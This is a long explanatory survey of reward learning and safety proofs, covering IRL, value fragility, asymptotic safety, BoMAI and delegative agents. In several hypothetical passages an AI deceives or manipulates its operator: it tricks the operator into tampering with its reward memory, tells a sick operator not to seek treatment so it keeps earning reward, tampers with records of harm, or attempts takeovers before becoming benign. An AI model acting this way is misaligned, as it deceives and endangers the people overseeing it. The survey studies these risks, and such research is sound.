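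IRL gets special attention because it can learn from ordinary behaviour, which is far more plentiful than human ratings of a system's answers. Skalse argues that IRL may be workable if errors in the inferred reward function are roughly proportional to errors in the behavioural model, but that otherwise "we should probably give up on IRL".

By that test, the theorems about discount factors and dynamics are discouraging, but they aren't decisive because they cover only the worst case. All three standard models also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, while behavioural research suggests that people are most impatient over short delays. Skalse lists more realistic models and weaker definitions of regret as directions for further work.

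One reader objected to the claim that the agenda "tackles" outer alignment, the problem of specifying what we want an AI system to do. Skalse replied that it could come close to solving the problem, because the research should show either how reward learning can work or precisely why it can't. That is a reasonable defence, but a proof that reward learning can't work would leave designers without a method. Skalse also concedes that the agenda doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system actually pursue the objective it was given, and that this may be the bigger problem. Even a perfect theorem about learned rewards would therefore cover only part of what people need to know about a system's safety.

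### Small errors on average, large losses in use

STARC distances limit regret, but developers usually measure something else, such as a reward function's average error on its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri, Skalse and others, reports in its subtitle that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

A learned reward function can have a small average error and still cause a large loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a robot's learned reward function is right about everything except throwing a customer's order in the bin, which it scores as 1 instead of 0. If an order is binned in one record out of 1,000, the average error is only 0.001. But if the best action has a true reward of 0.9, the robot bins every order and loses 0.9 each time.

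Good coverage prevents this. If every combination of state and action makes up at least a share m of the data, an average error of ε means that no single reward is wrong by more than ε / m, and the robot's average loss per step is at most 2ε / m. If m is 0.001, the average error must be no more than 0.00001 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.02 per step. Records of competent people rarely have such coverage, because competent people seldom take bad actions such as throwing orders away.

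Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study another kind of small error, mistaking a means for an end. Suppose a customer queues for coffee, which is worth 1 and ends the task. A robot learns this correctly but also assigns a reward of 0.02 to each minute in the queue. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, queueing forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, so the robot keeps letting others go ahead and never buys the coffee. With γ at 0.9, queueing forever is worth only 0.2, and the error is harmless. The loss therefore depends on the robot being patient and able to collect the small reward repeatedly.

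A wrong behavioural model can cause this mistake. The observer did not know how patient the person was, assumed a discount factor of 0.5, and so wrongly gave the walk to the café a reward of 0.4. Suppose the café then removes its seats, and the robot can either play the radio at home, which it knows is worth 0.1 per step, or walk the person to the café and back. Even with the correct discount factor of 0.9, the robot values the radio at 1 and endless walking at about 2.1. It therefore walks the person back and forth all day. The person gets nothing from this and misses the radio, which was the only reward still available.

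### How strict a check would have to be

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether developers could catch bad objectives by checking them before release. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and people give each one a value between 0 and 1. An agent passes the check if its values differ from people's on at most a fraction β of the states (this β is unrelated to the rationality parameter). The agent then optimises the world with ever greater power. Its values count as catastrophic if, in the limit, this always leads to the state people value least.

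In the example, two trains approach a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Each train can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, so it passes any check that allows errors in a quarter of them. Cross and colleagues prove that when people consider no state perfect, catastrophic values can pass unless the check allows no errors. They do this by copying the human values and changing the worst state's value to 1. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, and an error in one of them is enough to make the agent's values catastrophic.

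If people value some states at exactly 1, the check can be less strict, because a catastrophic agent must also be wrong about all of those states. If both trains going straight were worth 1, a catastrophic agent would have to get at least two of the four values wrong. In a continuous world, where values change gradually from state to state, Cross and colleagues prove that no limit on the share of errors is strict enough. An agent can match people's values almost everywhere but have a narrow spike in its own values at the worst state, which random sampling will almost always miss.

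At the junction, the STARC distance between the two sets of values is 0.75, large enough to reveal the problem. In a larger world, the distance can be small even when the agent makes the worst choice. If 1,024 outcomes have human values spread evenly from 0 to just under 1, and the agent is wrong only about the value of the worst outcome, the distance is about 0.05, yet the agent still chooses that outcome. This doesn't contradict Skalse's bound, because the constant U can be large in a large environment, and here it must be at least 18. A distance that is safe in one environment may therefore be far too large in another.

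Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about everything people care about, but in different proportions. A restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice all satisfaction to serve more meals. If the possible outcomes are bounded, the agent always reaches an outcome where improving one thing would make another worse, so the loss is limited by how much people dislike the worst of these outcomes. If the restaurant's owner would find all of them acceptable, the agent's different priorities do little harm.

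All these theorems show that catastrophic values can pass a check, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked example isn't natural, and they expect most values that pass a strict check to be good. To calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each set of values. They could assume that training favors simple functions, but the result would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

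The results also assume unlimited optimising power, and a weak agent with these values does little damage. One of the paper's optimisers uses the Boltzmann formula, with a parameter k for power. If the agent at the junction starts with all four outcomes equally likely, the average human value is 0.50. It falls to 0.49 when k is 1, 0.26 when k is 10, and less than 0.01 when k is 50.

Cross and colleagues therefore suggest designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one. With ten switches and one wrong value, a quantilizer that chooses from its top 10% would pick the worst state about once in 100 decisions instead of every time, which is much better but still too often for any railway.

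## Why learning from evidence rules out certainty of lifelong safety

An agent that learns from evidence can get unlucky evidence, even if it has a perfect model of the person. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019), AI safety researcher Michael Cohen used this fact to show that nobody could be certain such an agent would be safe for its whole life. The result holds even if the designers have solved nearly everything that the earlier theorems showed to be difficult, and have built an agent that understands which observations are evidence about the objective humanity would endorse on reflection.

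### From cosmic rays to a terrible objective

The argument has five steps:

1. An agent that learns its objective can come to believe in almost any objective, depending on what it observes.
2. Some finite sequence of observations would therefore convince it that every human would be better off dead.
3. Cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory. By chance, they could flip exactly the bits that would turn the agent's real observations into that sequence.
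4. The probability of this is tiny, but it is above zero.
5. The probability that the agent is safe for its whole life is therefore below one.

Suppose the false record differs from the true one in 1,000 bits, and each bit independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping. The chance that they all flip is then 1 in 10¹²⁰⁰⁰. Cohen calls this "a risk I'm willing to take" and isn't arguing that value learning is dangerous. But if designers can't prove that an agent is certain to stay safe, what should they try to prove instead, and can they aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety?

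A designer could try to block step 1 with a prior that rules out every terrible objective, since a Bayesian agent never comes to believe a hypothesis that its prior rules out. But the designer would have to recognise all the terrible objectives in advance, and if the prior also ruled out the right objective by mistake, the agent could never learn it. Cosmic rays could flip the bits that store the prior, but they could also rewrite the program of a machine that learns nothing. The problem specific to agents that learn is that they can go wrong even when all the hardware works.

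### Honest but noisy evidence

Take the café customer who orders the better of two drinks 73% of the time, and an observer who names whichever drink the customer has ordered more often. The customer is honest and the record is accurate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that after n independent orders the chance that the better drink does not have a majority is at most

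exp(−2n · (p − ½)²)

where p is the probability of ordering the better drink. With p at 0.731, each further order shrinks the bound by about 10%. It falls below one in a million after 130 orders and below one in a billion after 195. The inequality is cautious, and the exact figure after 130 orders is about one in 56 million. It never reaches zero, though, because the customer could make the same slip every time. The chance of 130 slips in a row is about 1 in 10⁷⁴.

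Those figures are for a single moment. A robot that serves drinks every day needs the record to be right every day, and early on it often isn't. The first order is a slip 27% of the time, and the chance that the worse drink is ahead at some point is 37%. If the robot waits for 130 orders before it acts, adding up Hoeffding's bound for every later day shows that it has a better than 99.999% chance of never serving the wrong drink, but no waiting time raises this to 100%.

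The argument doesn't rule out asymptotic safety, because the same sum is finite. When the probabilities of a series of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. The record will therefore mislead the observer on only finitely many days, and after the last of them the observer will always name the right drink, though nobody can say in advance which day will be the last.

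Cohen's reasoning about cosmic rays is similar. Over a long enough time, the share of flipped bits settles at its true average, which is so small that a competent learner should be able to allow for it. Everything else the agent sees eventually outweighs one false sequence, however convincing. Cohen admits that this argument is hard to justify without a concrete design for the agent. The argument also depends on the agent continuing to receive evidence, which it wouldn't if it had acted on the false sequence and killed everyone.

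### Which replies succeed

One reader objected that the title overstates the result, since the post shows only that nobody yet has concrete non-asymptotic results for value learning. The reader is right about the title, because the five steps rule out safety with probability one but leave room for safety with probability 99.999%, which is much stronger than a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Cohen's original wording, that the agent is "not safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1", was also ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent is certain to be unsafe. Cohen confirmed that this wasn't the intended meaning and edited the sentence.

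The false record needs only a finite number of flips, and if each has a probability above zero, so does their product. In another reply, a reader argued that a possible event can still have probability zero. If you pick a number at random between 0 and 1, the probability of getting exactly 1 is zero, although 1 is as likely as any other number. But that example depends on there being infinitely many numbers to choose from. The same reader doubted that the flips would become almost certain before the universe runs down. They very probably wouldn't, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

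The reader who objected to the title also suggested finite-sample bounds, which they expected to be available for Markov decision processes but probably not for more general environments. This is promising but incomplete, because a bound that applies only after a certain time does not limit what happens before then. Another reader replied that agents that can hand decisions to a human advisor already have guarantees that are more than asymptotic.

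### Bounds that cover a whole lifetime

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound on how far an agent's belief in the true theory of the world can fall. If the agent's prior gives that theory a probability above zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's belief in it never falls below δ times its starting value.

The proof uses 1 divided by the agent's belief in the truth, a number that grows when the evidence misleads the agent. Suppose the customer prefers coffee and the agent starts out 50% sure of this, so the number is 2. An order of coffee raises the belief to 0.731 and lowers the number to 1.37, while an order of juice lowers the belief to 0.269 and raises the number to 3.72. The average, weighted by how often each order happens, is still 2 (0.731 × 1.37 + 0.269 × 3.72). Bengio and colleagues compare this to a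 share whose price isn't expected to rise. If the share had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could buy it, wait for that rise and expect a profit, which contradicts the assumption that the price isn't expected to rise. So the belief has at most a 1% chance of ever falling from 50% to below 0.5%. For this customer, the actual chance is about 0.25%.

A belief of 0.5% in the true theory gives little protection if the agent acts only on the theory it finds most likely, so the agent must also consider less likely theories. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a guardrail that blocks an action if it is too likely to cause harm under any credible theory. A theory is credible if the agent's belief in it is at least a fraction α of the agent's combined belief in that theory and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the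 true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always remains credible and the guardrail never underestimates the risk.

In a test of this guardrail, a simulated agent chose among ten options, any of which could "explode" and end the run if its reward was too high. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, a 99% guarantee would need α below about 0.00001. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. A lifetime guarantee is therefore possible, but a designer who wants more certainty may end up with an agent that does almost nothing.

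Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a lifetime guarantee about behaviour. Their agent receives its rewards directly instead of inferring them from a person's choices. It considers the likeliest models of the world that together make up a share b of its belief, and it plans for the worst case among them. It can also let a human mentor choose its action. For any event in a broad class, the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

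(1 − b) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world, and c compares w with the prior probability of a world that is identical except that all reward stops once the event happens. The designer doesn't need to describe the event, so the guarantee covers disasters that nobody has thought of. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1% requires b to be at least 0.99999. Setting b to 1 would remove the risk, but every action would then be worthless in some world the agent considered, and the agent would leave every decision to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make it impossible to limit regret in every environment, so this lifetime guarantee doesn't promise good performance from the start.

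### Whether more data makes an agent harder to mislead

The reader who raised the point about probability zero also argued that an agent with more data would need more contrary data to change its mind. Of the replies to Cohen's argument, this one most reduces its practical importance. After 130 orders, the better drink is ahead by about 60 on average, and the chance that the worse drink ever catches up from there is about 1 in 10²⁶. By contrast, if the daily risk stayed at one in a million instead of falling, the chance of at least one disaster in a million days would be 63%.

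The reply holds for random errors but not for an error that affects all the evidence in the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learns about harm from a recording system. One theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the system records harm. While the system works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative probability. If the system ever fails, the data will make the agent more confident in the theory about recordings, which is the wrong one.

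Bengio and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious agent would keep both theories on its credible list for as long as the recording system works. If tampering with the recordings is harmful under the theory about real harm, the agent could then avoid the first act of tampering. This protects against tampering by the agent, but not against the recording system breaking on its own.

### What an asymptotic promise permits

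The same problem is central to the theorem that prompted Cohen's post. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). A human operator types in BoMAI's rewards, so it isn't an IRL agent, but it still has to learn how the world works from evidence.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's rewards, and these are fixed before anything it has said can affect the outside world, so it has nothing to gain from power there.

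However, BoMAI has to learn this. It might suppose that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. The two are the same until somebody tampers with the memory, so BoMAI can't distinguish them through ordinary experience. An agent that believed its reward was the stored number might try to trick the operator into having somebody change it after the operator left the room.

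Cohen and colleagues deal with this by using a prior that multiplies a model's probability by a fixed factor below one for every extra memory cell it uses during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to represent the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. With a factor of ½, a model that needs 20 more cells starts out about a million times less likely.

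They call a model benign if, according to it, the agent can't affect its current rewards by way of the outside world. The theorem says that BoMAI will, from some episode on, always plan with a benign model. The probability of this approaches one as the factor approaches zero. The proof combines three facts:

1. With probability one, the model that BoMAI finds most likely eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour almost perfectly.
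2. If the factor is small enough, BoMAI will probably, from some episode on, stop using models that need more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
3. By assumption, every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that.

This requires four assumptions:

- BoMAI's prior includes the true environment. To satisfy this, BoMAI has to consider simulations of the entire world, so nobody could actually run it.
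- Accurate models that aren't benign need more memory, as in step 3. Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which is only weak support.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody tampers with the computer, which also has to run the algorithm correctly. This excludes the cosmic rays from Cohen's argument.

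Even in the limit, the theorem guarantees less than most people mean by "safe". BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, true or not. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen's post about the theorem, Wei Dai imagines an operator with worrying symptoms who asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI says yes, the operator leaves and BoMAI gets no more reward, so it says no.

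The theorem's guarantee applies only in the limit. It gives no bound on when the benign period begins, so BoMAI could plan with a dangerous model for a million episodes without contradicting it. No finite record could show that an agent had violated such a guarantee, because the benign period could still begin later.

An earlier version of BoMAI used a different device, a form of amnesia, to guard against the false belief about stored rewards. One commenter argued that Cohen probably didn't need it to prove the theorem, because the false belief loses probability each time the agent acts on it and the prediction fails, which can happen only finitely often. Cohen replied that such an agent would be learning by trial and error with unsafe behaviour, which the proof for BoMAI deliberately avoids. That is a real advantage of the design, but the theorem's conclusion is the same for both agents.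 Someone who knows only that an agent is asymptotically benign can't tell whether it will attempt a few takeovers first. Paul Christiano commented that asymptotic safety of this kind is easier to achieve than Cohen suggested if we assume that "nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time", an assumption that is false in an environment with traps.

Cohen considered having a human choose all the actions for an opening period. In the earlier version of BoMAI, a long enough period would deal with the beliefs about memory. But a longer period would also delay BoMAI's ability to accurately predict the results of its own choices, so the theorem still wouldn't apply for some time.

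Cohen and colleagues make only informal claims about BoMAI's early episodes. They expect it to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans involving it. This is plausible, since a human could demonstrate the rule about the door in the first few episodes, but it is still a guess about the order in which BoMAI would learn things. The theorem would hold even if the guess were wrong.

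## Proofs for agents that can ask a person for help

An agent can't safely learn which mistakes are permanent by making them. Suppose the earlier robot, which had to choose between a café and a cellar that locks behind whoever enters, can't tell the two doors apart. It earns 1 per round in the café and nothing anywhere else. If it takes the left door with probability p and the right door otherwise, then over n rounds it expects to lose (1 − p) · n if the café is on the left and p · n if it is on the right. One of these losses is at least n/2, and staying outside loses n in either case, so no robot can guarantee good results in both.

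Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of worlds to explain why most theorems about regret avoid the problem. Some assume the environment has no traps, and others assume the agent returns to the start after each episode. A third group compares the agent only with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that a robot locked in the cellar does perfectly by that standard, because nothing it could do there would earn more. Kosoy notes that algorithms built for general environments under these weaker standards explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

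The robot needs knowledge that it can't get by experiment. A designer could try to write this knowledge into the robot's prior, but what people know about danger is complex and partly intuitive, so it may be easier to let the robot ask somebody.

### An agent that delegates

Kosoy had already proposed such an agent in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In each round the agent either acts or delegates, and if it delegates, a person called the advisor chooses the action. The agent sees what the advisor chose and what happened next. The advisor knows how the world works and what the rewards are. The agent knows neither and never sees a reward, so it has to learn what the advisor wants from the advisor's choices. (This makes the setting a special case of an assistance game.)

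The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which specifies a world, a reward function and the advisor's behavior. The true hypothesis must be on the list. Kosoy writes the discount factor as γ = e^(−1/t), where the horizon t is roughly the number of rounds that matter. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of about 9.5, and 0.999999 gives one of a million. Total value runs from 0 to 1, so at a horizon of a million, one round is worth about a millionth.

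Kosoy measures the advisor's rationality, β, on the same scale. If an action loses a share x of the total value, the advisor chooses it at most e^(−βx) times as often as their most likely action. A Boltzmann-rational advisor satisfies this condition. The condition implies that the advisor's most likely action is always optimal.

For a list of N hypotheses, the agent in the proof follows these steps:

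1. Begin with equal belief in every hypothesis, and update by Bayes' rule after each round.
2. Discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below t^(−1/3).
3. For each action, calculate the expected loss, meaning the share of total value that the agent would lose by taking this action now and behaving optimally afterwards, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.
4. If the smallest expected loss is below 1 / (β · t^(1/3)), take that action. Otherwise, delegate.

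At the two doors, the robot gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, so each door has an expected loss of 0.5. With a horizon of a million and β at 31,623, the threshold is about 0.0000003. Both losses are above it, so the robot delegates. The advisor walks into the café, and the robot discards the other hypothesis.

According to the theorem, if β grows faster than t^(2/3), the agent's total value approaches the best possible value as the horizon grows, whichever hypothesis is true. There can be infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on.

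The proof bounds how often the agent delegates. When every action has a substantial expected loss, the hypotheses must disagree about what to do, so they also predict different advice. Each delegation therefore provides an average amount of information at least proportional to 1/t^(2/3). The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the number of delegations can't grow faster than t^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the limit is 10,000 delegations in a million rounds (1%) and a million in a billion rounds (0.1%).

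The agent doesn't need to identify the reward function, because if two hypotheses predict the same advice in every situation, the advisor's most likely action is optimal under both. The assumption about the advisor also excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The theorem doesn't refute that argument, because Kosoy assumes a link between behaviour and reward instead of deriving one.

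### How rational the advisor has to be

A reader of Kosoy's post explained where the power of 2/3 comes from. Suppose the agent delegates whenever the expected loss is above 1 / (β · t^(1/x)), for some number x. It then loses value in two ways:

- Acting alone: there are about t rounds that matter, and each loses up to the threshold, for a total of t^(1 − 1/x) / β.
- Delegating: the agent delegates about t^(2/x) times, and the advisor's imperfect choices lose about 1/β each time, for a total of t^(2/x) / β.

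A higher threshold increases the first loss and reduces the second. When x is 3, both losses equal t^(2/3) / β, which shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

| How rationality grows | Loss term at a horizon of one million | Loss term at a horizon of one billion |
|---|---|---|
| t^0.6 | 2.51 | 3.98 |
| t^(2/3) | 1 | 1 |
| t^0.75 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| t | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Total value is at most 1, so the guarantee is empty if the loss term is 1 or more. If β grows as t^0.75, the loss term shrinks, but halving it takes a horizon 4,096 times as long.

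These figures omit constants, which are large. For three actions and six hypotheses, the proof multiplies the loss term by about 357. If β equals t, the bound on the average loss falls below 1 at a horizon of about 48 million rounds. If β is t^0.75, this takes more than 10³⁰ rounds. The agent may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The requirement that people be more rational when the horizon is longer is partly a matter of units. The café customer whose β is 1 for each order has a β of about t on Kosoy's scale, because each order is worth only 1/t of the total, and this is more than the theorem requires. The assumption is much harder to satisfy when mistakes have delayed effects. At a horizon of a million, with β at 31,623, an action that loses 300 rounds' worth of reward must be less than 1/10,000 as likely as the best action, even if it is very hard to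 see how the action causes the loss.

### Can a fallible advisor keep the agent out of traps?

Another reader objected that a soft maximiser, such as a Boltzmann-rational advisor, gives every action, even a fatal one, a nonzero probability. Kosoy agreed that the advisor might enter a trap, but replied that the probability of this goes to zero as the horizon grows. In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a trap, a second earns 0 and a third earns 1. The trap destroys all future value, so an advisor with a β of 31,623 enters it with probability at most e^(−31,623).

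The same advisor can be almost indifferent between the two safe actions, because choosing the worse one wastes only a single round. They might pick the better one just 50.8% of the time. If the agent always delegated, it would earn only about half the possible reward. Instead, it delegates for a while, notes which action the advisor picks most often, and then takes that action itself.

After 10,000 delegations, the better action is ahead with about 94% probability. At a horizon of a billion, with a million delegations and β still growing as t^0.75, the probability is 99.8%. If β grew only as t^(2/3), it would be 69% at both horizons.

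An agent will risk a disaster without asking for help if the chance is small enough, because its total reward is limited and a trap can take away at most all of it. If disasters were infinitely bad, it would always ask. A loss term of 0.32 could therefore mean that the robot earns about a third less reward than it should or that it has about a one-in-three chance of ending up in the cellar, which are equally good outcomes under the theorem.

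Kosoy's theorem is about a family of agents, each designed for a particular horizon t, with an advisor who becomes more careful as t grows. The last objection, about regret, applies to a single agent that runs forever. If that agent has a fixed probability p of entering a trap, its regret over t rounds is at least proportional to p · t, so its average regret never goes to zero. In Kosoy's family, p shrinks as t grows, so p · t grows more slowly than t and average regret can still go to zero.

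This answer is correct, but the designer must choose the horizon first, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about how a robot designed for a million rounds will behave if somebody leaves it running for a billion. Some risk remains at any one horizon, as we would expect from Cohen's argument about misleading evidence.

### When the advisor is wrong or corrupted

No realistic advisor knows exactly how the world works, so Kosoy adds a corollary for an advisor who only has beliefs about it. The advisor must be rational given those beliefs, and the beliefs must be calibrated according to the agent's prior. For example, if the advisor is 90% sure that the café is on the left, then an agent that knew this, and nothing else about the doors, would also be 90% sure. Under these conditions, the agent's expected value approaches the highest that any policy could achieve, where both values are calculated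 using the advisor's beliefs.

In the doors example, going left is the best policy according to the advisor's beliefs, with an expected value of 0.9. If the café is actually on the right, the robot stays in the cellar permanently and the guarantee still holds. Kosoy calls this "arguably the best we can expect". If the designer is also the advisor, this is a reasonable defence, because the designer can only use their own beliefs to decide whether to run the robot, and by those beliefs running it is close to the best available plan. The defence is less reassuring to other people the robot might affect if they have good reason to think the advisor is wrong.

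A stronger result holds when an agent could safely learn to tell apart the worlds the advisor considers possible. The agent then does nearly as well as possible in the real world, not just according to the advisor's beliefs. For example, if the advisor doesn't know which of two coffee machines works, the robot can try both.

The advisor may also become corrupt, for example if somebody sabotages the advice channel or the agent manipulates the advisor. Kosoy's theorem covers this under two conditions. First, some policy must almost certainly avoid corruption for much longer than the horizon while giving up almost no value. Second, until corruption happens, the advisor must act as if the agent would do the greatest possible harm once it does. The advisor then avoids corruption as they would a trap, and the agent learns to do the same.

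The advisor is assumed to treat corruption as the worst thing that could happen, which Kosoy describes as "unrealistically strong". The advisor may not need to fear corruption so much, because by the time it happens the agent might know enough to detect it and carry on alone. Real people can also fear it too little. Someone who gradually comes to trust a flattering assistant isn't treating manipulation as the worst possible outcome.

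### An advisor who is merely sane

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy assumes much less about how well the advisor chooses actions. An advisor is ε-sane if they never take an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, take an optimal action with probability above ε, so they may choose worse actions most of the time.

The agent can't infer the rewards from watching this advisor. Suppose the advisor orders juice nine times out of ten and coffee the other time. If ε is 0.05, this behaviour is sane whether they prefer juice or coffee. The agent can tell that both drinks are safe, but not which is better, however long it watches. In Delegative Reinforcement Learning (DRL), the agent therefore sees the rewards as well. It learns which actions are safe from the advisor and which of those are good from the rewards.

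| | Delegative IRL | Delegative RL |
|---|---|---|
| Does the advisor enter traps? | Very rarely | Never |
| How often does the advisor choose the best action? | More often than any worse action | With a probability above ε |
| Who sees the rewards? | Only the advisor | The agent too |
| Total loss over n rounds | n^(2/3) | n^(3/4) |
| Number of delegations | t^(2/3) | t^(1/4) |

The last two rows omit constants, and the n^(2/3) figure applies when β grows in proportion to t. The DRL assumption about traps is stricter, since even a tiny probability of entering one violates it.

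The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper uses this strictness. It assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves:

1. Divide time into intervals. At the start of each, pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plan to follow its best policy.
2. Before each action, check whether every remaining hypothesis says that the advisor might take it. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, delegate.
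3. After each round, update the probabilities and discard any hypothesis that has fallen below a threshold η.
4. If this discards the hypothesis that the agent is following, take any action that is known to be safe until the interval ends, and delegate when there is none.

The agent needs to delegate only about 32 times at a horizon of a million and 178 times at a horizon of a billion, if we ignore constants. It can learn a lot from a single piece of advice, because an action the advisor takes can't be a trap.

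The agent still runs a small risk, because it may discard the true hypothesis. With N hypotheses, the probability of this is at most η · (N − 1), or 5% when N is 6 and η is 0.01. If the agent never discarded hypotheses, it would have to keep asking for help as long as any of them, however unlikely, implied that an action was unsafe.

The bound on the loss, as a share of total value, shrinks as t^(−1/4), which is 0.03 at a horizon of a million. But it grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With six hypotheses, three actions and ε at 0.1, the other factors multiply the 0.03 by at least 32, not counting a constant that Kosoy doesn't specify. A useful guarantee therefore needs either few hypotheses or a very long horizon.

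If the agent can see its rewards, somebody must supply a reward signal that can't go wrong, which is the problem IRL was meant to solve. Kosoy's 2017 post deals with this by allowing corrupt states, in which both the rewards and the advice are unreliable. It requires that the advisor never enter a corrupt state and that the agent be able to do nearly as well as possible while avoiding them. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the same protection covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

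Kosoy concedes the requirement is still unrealistic for humans. It also makes the theory unsuitable for studying AI that prevents catastrophes, because it assumes the advisor can already avoid them all. MIRI reports a later variant in which the agent can deal with catastrophes the advisor couldn't handle alone. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy describes the approach as making whatever simplifying assumptions are needed, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and then relaxing them.

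Michael Cohen raised a different objection to the 2017 post. One of its proofs discards every state that the agent can't reach from the start. Cohen argued that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, which have no traps because the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Kosoy didn't reply there, but the objection seems mistaken. The robot can reach the cellar from the start, so the proof includes it. The robot can't get back, but the proof doesn't require it to. Plaut and colleagues also count Kosoy's 2019 theorem among the few regret guarantees for environments in which some states can't be reached from others.

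### Counting surprises

An agent can also act without asking and let the person correct it. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that works for the same person on one task after another. The agent knows how each task works and the task's own reward, such as a reward for parking in a given space, but not the person's general preferences, such as not boxing in other cars. If the agent's policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what to do. The aim is to limit the total number of surprises.

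The agent describes the person's preferences by d numbers, each between −1 and 1, and narrows them down geometrically:

1. Keep an ellipsoid, which is a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains the true preferences.
2. In each task, act as if the centre of the ellipsoid were the truth.
3. After a surprise, compare the demonstration with the agent's own policy. The demonstration is better under the true preferences but not under those at the centre, so the truth must lie on one side of a plane through the centre.
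4. Discard the other side, and draw the smallest ellipsoid that contains what is left.

Each surprise shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed proportion, and the cuts never remove preferences that are very close to the true ones. The volume therefore can't shrink forever, and the number of surprises is at most

2d · (d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

For ten features and an ε of 0.1, the bound is 1,065 surprises. Making ε ten times smaller raises it only to 1,571. The bound holds for any sequence of tasks, even one an adversary chooses to confuse the agent. If the same task keeps coming up, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never has to learn the preferences behind it.

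Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than some multiple of d · log(1/ε). In their proof, an adversary takes the d numbers in turn and sets tasks in which the agent has an even chance of being wrong. Each pass through all d numbers causes about d/2 mistakes and only halves the agent's uncertainty. For ten features and an ε of 0.1, that is roughly 17 mistakes, compared with the upper bound of 1,065.

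An agent that can choose its own tasks learns much faster. It can set up a task in which the person either stays in a state or leaves for one worth 0, then adjust the task's reward to find the point at which the person switches. One demonstration can test every state at once and halve the uncertainty about each state's reward. Seven demonstrations are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

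These results are strong because they cover tasks the agent has never seen. But limiting the number of mistakes doesn't ensure safety when one mistake can be irreversible. The bound counts a scraped bumper and a fatal crash equally, and it doesn't identify which of the 1,065 surprises might be the crash. A robot that walks into the cellar counts as only one surprise. The theorem also assumes that there will be a next task. The person could check each policy before the agent carries it out, but they would then have to keep checking every task, including the ones the agent gets right.

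### Limiting the total risk

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a stricter standard. They measure the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether by multiplying its chances of avoiding it in each round. An agent with a 0.1% risk per round looks safe on average, but its chance of surviving a million rounds is about e^(−1,000). To keep the total risk over those rounds at 1%, the average risk per round must be about one in 100 million.

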